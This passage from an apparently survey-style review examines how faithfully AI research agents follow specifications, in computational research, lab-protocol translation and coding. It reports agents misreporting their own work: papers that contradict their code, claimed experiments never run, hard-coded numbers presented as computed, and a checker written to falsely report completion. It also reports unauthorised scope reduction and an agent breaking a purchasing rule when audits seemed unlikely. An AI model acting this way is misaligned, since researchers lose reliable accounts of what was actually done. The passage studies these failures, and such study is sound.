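Both kinds of benchmark rely on results that people have already obtained. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked agents to carry out research that nobody had yet published. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and related fields. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. Another was to replace the hand-designed part of a model of the forces between atoms with a learned one.

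The agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed specification. The specification listed what to keep fixed, what the agent could choose, what it had to deliver, what would count as success, and every condition the graders would check. Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications, and the scientists made 112 corrections, some of which supplied details that a specialist might take for granted. For the force model, one scientist added that the old and new models must use exactly the same training set and that each chemical element needs its own cutoff distance.

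Nine agents attempted all 15 projects and produced 135 papers with code and logs. Lee and colleagues judged each submission on three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the paper honestly reports what the code and logs show.
- **Completeness:** the agent has delivered all the required material.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

In all, 114 submissions failed the integrity check. Only one was complete, and none met the scientist's conditions, so none passed all three tests.

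The last result is weaker evidence about fidelity than it seems, because some of the conditions require a good outcome, for instance that the new force model be at least as accurate as the old one. An agent could follow the specification exactly and still fail because the idea did not work. Of the 135 submissions, 83 missed scientific targets of this sort.

Two other counts measure fidelity more directly. In 120 of the 135 submissions, the agent did not meet the requirements for the method or protocol. In 90, the paper did not match its own code, so a reader would be misled about what the agent had run. An agent that changed the method and said so would fail only the first test. At least 75 submissions must have failed both, since the two counts add up to 210. In those submissions, the step that the paper misdescribed may not be the one that broke the protocol.

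Among the remaining integrity failures, 85 submissions had papers with numbers that contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Contradictory numbers can come from careless reporting of a faithful run, but claiming an experiment that never took place is a silent deviation. Fewer submissions used held-out data during development (23), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21) or misreported the baseline (15). Two presented hard-coded numbers as computed results.

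The agents differed greatly. The first four columns of the table show numbers of submissions out of 15, and the last shows the share of the scientist's requirements that each agent met.

| Agent | Passed integrity check | Paper and code differ | Numbers contradict records | Claimed work not done | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 84% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 75% |
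| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 60% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 44% |

The integrity check is strict, since failing a single item fails the whole submission. If agents needed only 90% of the items, GPT-6-Astra would pass on 13 projects and GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine each. The other six agents would still pass on none. Newer models often reported their work much more honestly than older models from the same company. Claude Opus 5 described its code wrongly in 12 papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in five. GPT-6-Astra never did so, and a researcher could usually trust its account of the work, but all 15 of its submissions fell short of the specification in some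 way.

### Self-directed scope reduction

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 randomly chosen runs to see how the work had gone wrong. In 21 of them, they found "self-directed scope reduction", in which the agent replaces required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective, without permission. Using an easier comparison is a substitution, while running fewer experiments is a different kind of deviation. Lee and colleagues accept that a scientist might reasonably make such changes, but the agent was supposed to carry out someone else's plan.

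Two other habits were more common. In 58 of the 64 runs the agent was too easily satisfied by its own checks, and in 34 it recognised a shortfall but wrote it up or worked around it instead of fixing it. In an example of the first habit, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but the launch script included only one size. The agent then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against the launch script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

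GPT-5.6-Sol showed the second habit. Its new method beat the baseline on one split of the data but did worse when fitted to the full dataset and on all three materials meant to test whether it generalised. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote the paper around these shortfalls, though it did disclose them. It is debatable whether it should have kept trying, since at some point a negative result should be accepted as the finding.

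A lack of resources does not easily explain any of this. Lee and colleagues set no time limit, chose the hardware after consulting the scientists, and restarted each agent up to five times unless it judged its own work complete. Across different projects by the same agent, longer runs did not score better.

The language model GPT-6-Astra, the agent that came first, graded every submission, including its own. It graded each one four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed. To test the grader, the scientists reviewed papers by three of the other agents without knowing which agent had written each paper. The grader agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. It also agreed with 83% of the weaknesses they raised that the grading criteria covered.

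This suggests that the grader recognises real faults. It does not show whether the grader also invents faults, because the test only counted those the scientists had found. The scientists' questions also did not ask them to compare the papers with the code, which the integrity check depends on. The test did not include GPT-6-Astra's papers, so the model's lead is less certain than the general finding that most submissions had serious problems.

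### Finishing a workflow without using the evidence

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how agents reason while they carry out an experiment. They ran three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, none of them recent) more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In some tasks the agent follows a known workflow, such as simulating a molten material. In others it has to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in an unknown solution.

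The best agents scored almost perfectly on molecular simulation and surface construction when the instructions gave close guidance. Scores fell as the tasks became broader or left more to the agent. The best agent scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the tasks on identifying ions and working out molecular structures.

Ríos-García and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label each step in a sample of the logs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and traced how the steps depended on each other. The sample had 619 runs, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* In 68% of them, the agent failed to use at least one result it had obtained. In 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and it revised its view in response to contradictory evidence in only 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models under test, but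 its labels agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 25 runs.

Agents ignored evidence most often in the workflow tasks, in 82% of runs, although they also performed best on these tasks. When the instructions prescribe each step, the agent seldom has to act on an intermediate result, so ignoring one usually does no harm. In this limited sense, an agent can run an experiment it does not understand. Ignoring an intermediate result is dangerous when the result shows that something is wrong, as MiniMax-M2.7's poor baseline did in RECLAIM.

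A correct result does not rule out this kind of failure. The position paper *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In eight of them, the agent used faulty reasoning to reach a result that looked right, and the reasoning failed when conditions changed.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better harnesses will not fix these problems. In their statistical analysis, the choice of harness accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the AI model's reasoning ability. But they compared only two simple harnesses. In Kohler's study, GPT-5.4 got 91% of signs right in OpenCode and 75% in another harness, so the choice can matter a good deal across a wider range of harnesses.

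### Separating the field from the task

These studies differ in much more than their fields, so they do not establish that agents are faithful in economics and unfaithful in physics. Kohler and colleagues used papers that people had already reproduced, and the most common results were regression coefficients. Some of the astrophysics tasks would take an expert weeks, and the national laboratory projects had no known answer. The astrophysics agents were also older than those in Kohler's study and the national laboratory projects. The scores measure different things too, from the sign of a coefficient to whether the agent met every requirement on a list.

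The best agents of 2025 earned 21% on PaperBench, in machine learning, and 22% on ReplicationBench, in astrophysics. These similar scores don't show that the field makes no difference, because PaperBench gave partial credit for code, while ReplicationBench counted only final numbers and broke each paper into tasks with detailed instructions.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative because they hold more things constant. When Nguyen and colleagues withheld the human team's code, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdicts less often, even though the claims and data were the same. Ríos-García and colleagues varied the amount of guidance within a field. In one set of tasks with an atomic force microscope, the easiest version gave every scan setting and the hardest gave only the objective. In both studies, as in the machine-learning benchmarks, agents did worse when they had to supply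 more of the procedure themselves. A small loss of detail may matter less. When Kohler and colleagues gave two agents a looser description of ten papers, the grades fell by about a third of a step, which was within the normal variation between runs.

None of these comparisons varies the familiarity of the field while keeping the difficulty and the quality of the description the same, so the evidence that familiarity matters is indirect. In astrophysics, the steps agents left out tended to need specialist knowledge. Ríos-García and colleagues also tested their three models on the facts each set of tasks required. The models differed least in machine learning, but two of the three largely lacked the knowledge needed to plan chemical syntheses or to work out molecular structures from spectra. A direct test would give the same agent two equally clear and difficult specifications, one for the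 usual procedure and one for an unusual procedure. Controlled experiments on models' defaults come closer to this than any comparison between fields.

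## Following laboratory protocols

Biologists and chemists already write detailed specifications called protocols, which give ordered instructions for handling samples, reagents and equipment. To run a protocol in a wet laboratory, where people or robots work with liquids and cells, an agent has to turn the text into physical actions, and this translation can change the experiment at several points. Few studies follow the process through to the finished experiment, so there is much more evidence on how well models read and correct protocols than on how well they carry them out.

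### From one sentence to seventeen transfers

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) translates protocols in stages. One of its examples is the instruction "Add 100 uL of blue dye reagent to every occupied well." A well is a small hollow in a plastic plate, and 100 microlitres is about two drops.

The system first records the protocol sentence as a single operation with a liquid, a volume and 17 target wells. The number 17 does not appear in the sentence, so the system has to get it from elsewhere. If it misses a well, one sample receives no dye. The system then expands the operation into 17 separate transfers, using a fixed vocabulary of 26 laboratory actions.

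Next, software assigns the transfers to a device, matches each well to a physical position and writes the device's code. The code must specify details that the sentence leaves open, such as whether the robot takes a fresh pipette tip for each well. If the wells hold different samples and the tip touches the liquid, a reused tip can carry one sample into the next. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) planted faults of this kind in code for the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot. One program reused a tip because a loop relied on the software's default tip setting, and code like this runs without an error message.

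Finally, the OT-2 robot moves the dye. It has no liquid sensor, so if it draws up an air bubble, a well gets too little dye while the robot's log still lists 17 completed transfers.

Other instructions expand even more. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026), washing a plate four times takes 34 device commands.

Li and colleagues' scores suggest that the early stages are more reliable. Two language-model judges compared the 26-action versions of 50 protocols with the originals and scored them 96 out of 100 for including the right operations and 95 for keeping the right relations between them. Writing device code was harder. In a test on 100 protocols, the system's code passed the device checks for 63% of the work that experts had marked as suitable for automation, and the judges gave it 54 out of 100 for fidelity to the experiment.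 Missing code scored zero, so this low score overstates how often working code changed the experiment. Without the staged translation, Claude Opus 5's code passed the checks for 50% of the work and scored 46 for fidelity. None of these tests included physical experiments.

### Answering questions about protocols

Most benchmarks test models only on written protocols. LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology research questions, includes a section called ProtocolQA. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that ProtocolQA's makers alter or remove a step in a published protocol. The model considers what would go wrong and picks the correction from a list. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83% of the 108 public questions correctly, compared with 79% for people and 53% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The successor, *LABBench2* (2026), uses longer protocols and sometimes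 requires the model to find the error in the published document itself. BioProBench tests models on recognising and correcting errors, putting steps in order and writing protocols.

These questions measure knowledge. A system that scores well can help someone check a protocol, but an agent that understands the steps may still fail to carry them out, as happened in astrophysics.

### Repairing and adapting protocols

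Li and colleagues also built a harder test of knowledge, in which the model gets a faulty protocol and no answers to choose from. It has to find the fault and repair it without changing the rest of the protocol. They planted one error in each of a set of sound published protocols, making 500 test cases for each of four types of error. A full repair scores 100, a partly correct one 50, and a failed or harmful one zero. In the last column of the table, LabCompiler also had access to lessons drawn from 400 earlier repairs.

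| Planted error | Example | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | LabCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | No quenching step before washing | 39 | 39 | 44 |
| Vague instruction | "500 µL of PBS" becomes "an appropriate amount of buffer" | 27 | 25 | 35 |
| Wrong setting or reagent | 37 °C becomes 4 °C | 53 | 61 | 64 |
| Steps that disagree | The number of samples changes partway through | 55 | 56 | 72 |

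GPT-5.6 Sol averages 43 here, although it beat people on the multiple-choice questions. The two tests use different protocols and scoring, but picking a correction from a list is evidently easier than writing one. The model identified 80% of the missing-step errors as missing steps, but its repairs of them scored 39.

Models score lowest on vague instructions, partly because they may have no way to recover a detail that has been removed from the text, such as a volume. The sensible response is to ask the researcher, but a model that only flags the gap leaves the error unresolved and scores zero. A model can therefore score better by guessing in the cases where a guess is most likely to change the experiment.

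Planted errors may also differ from the ones people make. Li and colleagues therefore collected 259 protocols with real mistakes from teams in iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition for students. LabCompiler scored 56 on these, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model it runs on, scored 40 on its own.

Scientists often change protocols for good reasons. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted on Benchling, a laboratory software platform, and turned the differences into 149 tasks. In each task, the model receives a scientist's question and the published protocol, and its written answer earns credit for addressing how the change affects other steps. Claude Opus 5 scored 59%, and the other eight models scored between 34% and 47%.

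Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks, did not let the models ask questions and had no human scores for comparison, so the results may understate how useful models are for routine changes. The models struggled most where the answer depended on an expert's sense of the most likely or best approach, which is tacit knowledge like that of Collins's laser builders. This benchmark also measures knowledge rather than execution, since nobody ran the modified protocols.

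### Assuming instead of asking

In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) tested a Claude-based agent that plans experiments for automated laboratories. A scientist describes the experiment in ordinary language, and the agent assembles a plan from the tasks the laboratory's devices can perform. Software checks, for example, that every device exists and every setting is within its permitted range, and the agent corrects any errors. In 65 attempts at four colour-mixing requests for a virtual laboratory, the agent's first plan was correct 97% of the time. In one of the two failures, the plan omitted the step of fetching a beaker before mixing the colours.

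The agent's errors came mainly from making assumptions instead of asking the scientist. When asked to weigh a vial, the agent assumed that the balance did not need zeroing. If an unzeroed balance reads three milligrams when empty, every vial will seem three milligrams too heavy. The software did not flag the missing step because a plan without zeroing is still valid. Angelopoulos and colleagues also counted all ten attempts at this request as correct, so even a task with a perfect success rate can involve an assumption that affects the measurement.

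A request to optimise a crystallisation process caused a similar problem. The agent optimised only the yield, while the laboratory's procedure also optimised purity and the removal of impurities. The agent also varied the shaking speed, which the laboratory kept constant. The request named no objectives, so the agent was filling a gap rather than disobeying an instruction. When it had a tool for asking the scientist questions, the agent noticed that the objectives were missing and asked about them. Angelopoulos and colleagues still think the agent most needs to improve at handling ambiguity.

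### Simulation before a real run

Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, ran a physical experiment using PCR, the standard way of copying DNA in a thermal cycler. Language models wrote the steps in English and translated them into commands for a pipetting robot, a robotic arm and several other machines. The laboratory's control software then sent these commands to a simulated copy of the laboratory, which reported collisions, missing plates and positions the arm could not reach.

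Five of the six models, all from 2025, omitted the steps to open the thermal cycler and the plate reader before inserting a plate. When given the simulator's error messages, every model produced a physically possible protocol within three attempts. Self-review worked less well. In a harder task with two plates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked its own commands repeatedly, resolved a conflict in where the plates should go and declared the protocol ready, but the robot would still have tried to push plates into closed machines.

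The simulator models movement but not liquids or chemistry. A protocol from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed all the simulator's checks even though it never peeled the seal off the plate, which must happen for the plate reader to give correct results. A researcher caught the omission. Hsu and colleagues have a person review each protocol after simulation because a model may change the science when it fixes a physical problem.

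In the real PCR run, the wells containing the target DNA gave a strong fluorescent signal, and the control wells without it stayed at baseline. Hsu and colleagues report that the readings were consistent with those from a scientist's manual run, but give no figures for the comparison. Among these protocol studies, only PRISM measures execution through to a biological result, and only for one procedure that tolerates some deviations. For instance, the order in which the robot adds the reagents does not affect this PCR, so a good result is weak evidence that the robot followed every detail.

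Hsu and colleagues checked a longer cell-staining protocol only in simulation and by expert review. The models chose different values for "room temperature", from 22 to 25 °C. When the plan called for storing a sealed plate at 4 °C indefinitely, GPT-5 put the plate in the incubator for 24 hours, while the other models omitted the storage step. All of the models disclosed this deviation in a note to the researcher.

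### Repairing a protocol or obeying it

One of the errors Li and colleagues planted changes an incubation temperature from 37 °C to 4 °C, and a model earns full marks for changing it back. But biologists sometimes chill cells on purpose. Cold cells largely stop taking in molecules from their surroundings, so a researcher can measure how much of a drug sticks to the surface without counting what has gone inside. An agent that changes this step to 37 °C runs a different experiment. It makes the same edit as an agent that repairs a real mistake, and both probably do so because 37 °C is the usual temperature.

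Li and colleagues argue that agents need to be able to repair protocols, because otherwise they may faithfully carry out an invalid experiment. However, every protocol in their benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often a model would alter a sound one.

AI systems could often alter protocols needlessly. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,304 faulty protocols and 1,345 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 76% of the faulty protocols but also 50% of the sound ones. GPT-6-luna flagged 75% of the faulty ones and 43% of the sound ones. If ten protocols in every 100 were faulty, a checker with Claude's error rates would flag about eight of those ten and 45 of the 90 sound ones, so more than four in five of its alarms would be false. A small model that Shao and colleagues trained for the task flagged 80% of the faulty protocols and 9% of the sound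 ones, but they trained it on errors made in the same way as those in the test.

Written rules can also reduce false alarms. Setty and colleagues gave five models 24 robot programs, 11 of them labelled correct. GPT-4o flagged ten of these 11, but only two of the ten had a real fault. When the models also received 22 rules about what each type of experiment requires, they each raised one to three false alarms and still caught every planted fault. Claude Opus 4's one remaining false alarm was about a program that used hand-written commands to pick up and drop each tip, which was unusual but worked.

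An agent can often tell a mistake from an unusual choice by asking what evidence there is of a mistake. Nobody intends to push a plate into a closed machine, or to prepare eight samples and then process twelve. An uncommon step gives much weaker grounds for a repair, so Shao and colleagues do not treat a difference from a reference protocol as an error in itself. The purpose of the experiment can settle many of the remaining cases. For example, 4 °C makes sense for measuring binding at the cell surface but not for growing the cells. The researcher can also mark an unusual step as deliberate, as in written contracts for code experiments.

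When none of this settles the matter, the agent should ask before it starts. A programmer can usually rerun code, but a laboratory may have used up the sample, and *BioAgent* (2026) notes that repeating a half-finished operation can itself violate the protocol. Li and colleagues' system similarly leaves a person to clarify any ambiguity that the evidence cannot resolve. It also records each change and the reason for it, so a researcher can see, for example, that 4 °C has become 37 °C and change it back.

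None of these benchmarks directly tests whether agents can make this distinction. A suitable test would pair protocols that share an unusual step, which the purpose of one requires and the purpose of the other rules out. An agent that changes only the faulty protocol is using the purpose to decide. An agent that changes both is following custom, and one that changes neither is following the text regardless of its purpose.

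### Checks on physical work

A simulation can show before the run whether the robots can perform the commands. Controls, samples whose results the researcher knows in advance, show whether the experiment worked. In PCR, a signal from a well that should contain no target DNA points to contamination, perhaps from a reused pipette tip.

Instrument records show what happened during the run. Some expensive pipetting robots record the pressure in each channel, which reveals a bubble or a missed transfer. Setty and colleagues added a camera to the cheaper OT-2 and used a vision-language model to judge doubtful images. The system detected a missing tip in all five test runs. When the robot dispensed only part of the liquid, the system detected the failure in three of five runs with red dye, three of five with yellow and none of five with water, which is hard to see in a clear tip.

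Most of these checks would miss an agent that warmed the chilled cells to 37 °C. The robots can perform the step, the pipetting would look normal, and a control without the drug would still give no signal. The researcher would need a control whose result depends on temperature, such as a molecule that cells take in at 37 °C but not at 4 °C. The researcher could also find the change by comparing the incubator's temperature record with the original protocol, but not by comparing it with the agent's repaired version, which the record would match.

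## Writing a specification an agent can follow

A good specification marks every unusual choice, such as the 4 °C step, as deliberate, which gives the agent a reason to leave it alone. But no specification can settle everything. For the probe experiment, the researcher would have to state which layer of the model to read, how to average the activations over a transcript, how heavily to penalise large weights in the probe, and what to do with transcripts that are too long. A complete description would have to be as detailed as the program itself, and even a program leaves some choices to the default settings of its software libraries. Researchers also omit what seems obvious to them and, like the builders of the TEA laser, may not know which details matter.

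### Gaps, ambiguities and contradictions

A gap is a choice that the specification does not mention, such as which layer to read. An ambiguity is an instruction that fits two readings. "Test the probe on new scenarios" could mean new transcripts from the same families or transcripts from new families, and a random split satisfies the first reading. A contradiction is an action that the instructions rule out. In the probe example, the researcher told the agent to hold out two families, but the agent shuffled all the transcripts.

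An agent is clearly unfaithful only when it contradicts the specification. If the researcher wanted layer 16 but didn't say so, an agent that reads layer 12 has still run the experiment as written, although it should report the choice. Stating the experiment's purpose leaves the agent fewer acceptable interpretations. For example, if the researcher states that the experiment measures performance in unfamiliar situations, a random split is no longer a fair reading of "new scenarios".

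Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such omissions in *AM-Bench*. They wrote a full version of each of 48 computing tasks, and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were missing or ambiguous. With full instructions, agents completed 77% of runs and respected the constraints in 99%. When the constraints were left out, agents respected them in only 4.7% of runs but still completed 77.5%, so the completion rate gave no hint of the omission. When the constraints were ambiguous, agents respected them in 47%. Agents can't be blamed for breaking rules they never received, and the tasks included tools that made breaking the rules easy.

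### How agents fill the gaps

Agents usually fill a gap in a specification with a default, which is often what the researcher wanted. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks such as explaining code, with requirements left out of the prompts. In 41% of cases, the models met the missing requirement almost every time. They did best on formatting and worst on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances. But defaults can change between model versions. After one update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to make its answers easy to skim. The same specification may therefore work with one model and fail with the next.

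Existing code can override a coding agent's default choices. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (*Precedent or Intent?*, 2026) asked four agents to extend a small web application. They tested six details that could each be written in two ways that worked equally well, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. With no relevant code to copy, all four agents preferred the same version of each detail. When the existing code used the other version and the instructions asked agents to follow its conventions, they switched in 359 of 360 trials. Files that did closely related work had far more influence than files elsewhere in the project.

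Two agents can make the same choice merely because they share a default, so their agreement is poor evidence that the specification was clear. In the probe experiment, an agent could also choose a random split because the researcher left an old script that uses one in the project folder.

Agents often do not notice that information is missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents that search the literature and write reports, using questions with details removed. The agents most often answered without noticing the omission. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, like the laboratory agent that assumed a balance did not need zeroing. With details missing, their search terms came less from the question and more from what the model had learned in training. The citations supported the reports as well as they had when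 the questions were complete, so a reader who checked only the citations would not have noticed that a report answered a different question.

### One document or sixty messages

Researchers often work out an experiment in conversation with an agent, which scatters the specification over dozens of messages. Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, call the resulting loss of fidelity SLUMP ("faithfulness loss under emergent specification"). They took 20 machine-learning papers from 2025 and listed 371 components that a faithful implementation should contain. Two coding platforms, Claude Code and Codex, then implemented each paper twice, once with the whole paper in a single prompt and once without seeing the paper, from about 60 requests that gradually revealed the method, starting with a vague idea.

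Yan and colleagues measured two kinds of loss. A language model scored each component's faithfulness to meaning from 0 (absent) through 2 (simplified) to 4 (a close match to the intended formula and its place in the system). Structural integration is the share of the functions and classes in the agent's separate modules that its final pipeline uses. It falls when an agent builds a module early and later writes a pipeline that bypasses it. The overall score gives the two measures equal weight.

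| Platform and condition | Faithfulness to meaning (0–4) | Structural integration (0–1) | Overall (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, single prompt | 3.03 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Claude Code, conversation | 2.72 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Codex, single prompt | 3.25 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Codex, conversation | 3.24 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

The single prompt gave a higher overall score than the conversation on 16 of the 20 papers with Claude Code and on 14 with Codex. Integration accounts for about two-thirds of Claude Code's loss in the conversation and nearly all of Codex's. Codex implemented the components equally faithfully either way, but in the conversation it used about half as much of its earlier work. An agent that rewrites a module risks testing one version and getting its results from another, though the rewrite is not a deviation in itself, because the second version may do the same thing.

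This happened with a network for modelling large biological molecules. Partway through the conversation, the user settled on a layer that updates three sets of numbers, including the molecule's coordinates. The agent built this layer correctly as a separate module, but its final model bypassed the module and no longer updated the coordinates. When given the whole paper in one prompt, the same platform kept all three updates. The agents' own tests did little to reveal such losses, because the share of tests passed was only weakly related to the overall score.

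The comparison does not isolate the effect of spreading the instructions out, because the paper also contained more information than the messages. Yan and colleagues found in their audit that the messages explicitly stated only two-thirds of the components, although an agent could at least partly infer nearly all of them. Some of the loss may come from gaps and ambiguities in the messages. Each platform also attempted each condition only once per paper.

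In a further test, Yan and colleagues kept the conversation and added ProjectGuard, a program that records design decisions and the code's structure, then briefs the agent before each request. Claude Code's faithfulness to meaning rose from 2.72 to 3.00, which recovered 90% of the loss. Codex had little to recover on this measure and gained little. These results support keeping the agreed decisions in one current document. After discussing an experiment, a researcher could also start a new session from that document, though Yan and colleagues did not test this simpler approach.

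### ReproAgent's contract

*ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) turns a paper into a contract, as the system ABE-Ralph does with an experiment. ReproAgent's contract is a structured list of requirements that software tracks from the paper to the finished code.

The system first divides the paper into passages and extracts every requirement that implies some code. One requirement came from a paper about fine-tuning a trained model without erasing its old skills, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

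(λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ\* is its value before fine-tuning, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on that weight, and λ sets the penalty's strength. ReproAgent recorded the requirement with an ID number, the supporting quotations and three tasks: compute *F* from the original model, add the penalty, and set λ to 10,000 by default.

Next, the system searches related projects, such as those the paper cites, for code that may fill the paper's gaps. It attaches each excerpt to a requirement and notes why the excerpt is relevant. An excerpt can be only weakly related to its requirement. For the penalty, the system chose code that creates the weights of an ordinary network layer, because the two shared common programming terms. It gave this match a confidence of 1.0, even though the code doesn't show how to compute the penalty.

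ReproAgent then freezes the list and assigns each requirement to at least one file. Each file gets a short contract, and the model writes one file at a time using that contract and its evidence. It also records which part of the file meets which requirement, and which choices it had to infer. A review marks every requirement as passed, missing, in the wrong place or inconsistent with the paper, while other checks run the code. The system repairs failures without reopening the requirements that passed. If it runs out of attempts, the failure stays in its records, where a researcher can find it.

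Hu and colleagues tested ReproAgent on a version of PaperBench that grades the code. With Gemini-3-Flash, it scored 39.7%, compared with 30.5% for the best other system using the same model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 73.7% and a competitor called DeepCode scored 73.5%. Each did better on ten of the 20 papers, so with the stronger model, a contract worked about as well on average as another well-designed workflow.

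Removing either half of the contract lowered the Gemini score on every paper. The average fell by 18.1 points without the reference code and by 14.1 without the requirements, and both reduced versions scored below the rival system's 30.5%. Hu and colleagues ran each setting once per paper. Removing the requirements also removed the review that checks them, so the test does not separate the benefit of the list from the benefit of checking it. The drops show how much ReproAgent depends on these two parts, but an ordinary agent might gain much less from a list of requirements.

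The results for individual papers suggest when a contract is worth writing. One paper proposed an unusual way of masking images and compared it with several named alternatives. ReproAgent scored 54% on this paper with the full contract and 21% without the requirements. Without them, its code kept the general structure but left out the named comparisons. On another paper, about neural networks that solve physical equations, for which there are many public examples, the score fell only from 61% to 53%, probably because the model's defaults were already close to what the paper required.

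### A specification for the probe experiment

The specification for the probe experiment can be short because the experiment departs from common practice in only one important way. The version below uses logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted activations. Regularisation is the penalty on large weights.

> Measure how accurately a simple probe detects deception in scenario families that were absent from its training data.
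>
> 1. Use all 2,000 transcripts. A family means every transcript built from one template, whatever its file name. The file `families.csv` lists the ten families.
> 2. Test on the job-reference and flat-rental families, and train on the other eight. Use this split even if the existing code has a different one. Transcripts within a family are near-copies, so a random split cannot answer the question.
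> 3. Do not use a random or stratified split, even if the family split gives low accuracy. Low accuracy is a useful answer.
> 4. Train a logistic regression on layer 16, averaging activations over the model's final reply. Keep layer 16 even if another layer scores higher, because we will compare this probe with earlier ones.
> 5. Choose the regularisation strength by holding out one training family at a time. Do not use the test families to make any choice.
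> 6. You may choose the software library, batch size and file layout. List your choices in the report.
> 7. Before using the test families, train on seven of the training families and test on the eighth, used-car sales, with the regularisation strength set to 1. Our earlier run scored 74%, and your score should be within one point of that.
> 8. Stop and ask me if family labels are missing, a template appears in both the training and test sets, more than 20 transcripts will not open, or you cannot reproduce the 74%. Save your work and do not run the final test until I reply.
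> 9. Report the accuracy for each test family, the families in each set as the code prints them, and every difference from these instructions. If there are no differences, write "none".

The first check is modeled on the successful agents in RECLAIM, which tested their own code against a published number before building on it. That evidence is only observational, and those agents may have been more careful in other ways. Reproducing the 74% tests the split as well as the data, because an agent that let used-car transcripts into the training set would probably score close to 93%. Reproducing the old 93% would test only the data, and would leave a random split in the code for the agent to copy.

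### Detail and length

A longer specification leaves fewer gaps, but the agent might overlook its most important instruction. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this by telling Claude Code to begin every function with a certain comment. Across 1,650 sessions, neither the length of the instruction file (25 to 500 lines) nor the instruction's position in it had a detectable effect on compliance. Compliance did tend to decline as the agent wrote more functions within a session.

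Yang and colleagues found that models from 2024 and 2025 followed each requirement less well when a prompt contained up to 19 of them, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%. This is compatible with McMillan's finding, because McMillan surrounded one simple instruction with other material, while Yang and colleagues made a single answer satisfy every requirement at once. Extra background therefore seems fairly harmless, but extra requirements for the same piece of work may not be. It is reasonable to specify in detail the choices where the default would be wrong, and to list the rest as choices the agent is free to make, as item 6 does, although none of these studies tested such a list.

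An agent also may not follow a specification even when it is detailed. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the instruction files in real software projects with the code that agents later wrote. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never.

### Rules and reasons

Stating a rule and its priority has good experimental support. In another test by Zhu and colleagues, all the existing code conflicted with what the researchers wanted. Two agents produced the desired version in none of 60 trials without guidance, in 38 with an example of the desired code, and in 59 with a written rule that took precedence over existing code. But both versions were equally easy to write, so a rule may work less well when the forbidden procedure is easier or gives a more impressive result.

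The case for explaining rules is weaker. *Think Before You Act* (2026) recommends giving each rule a reason and wording it positively, but bases this advice on earlier research instead of testing it. Some explanations can reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models a purchasing job and a rule that required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much. Ten models always obeyed the rule alone. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%.

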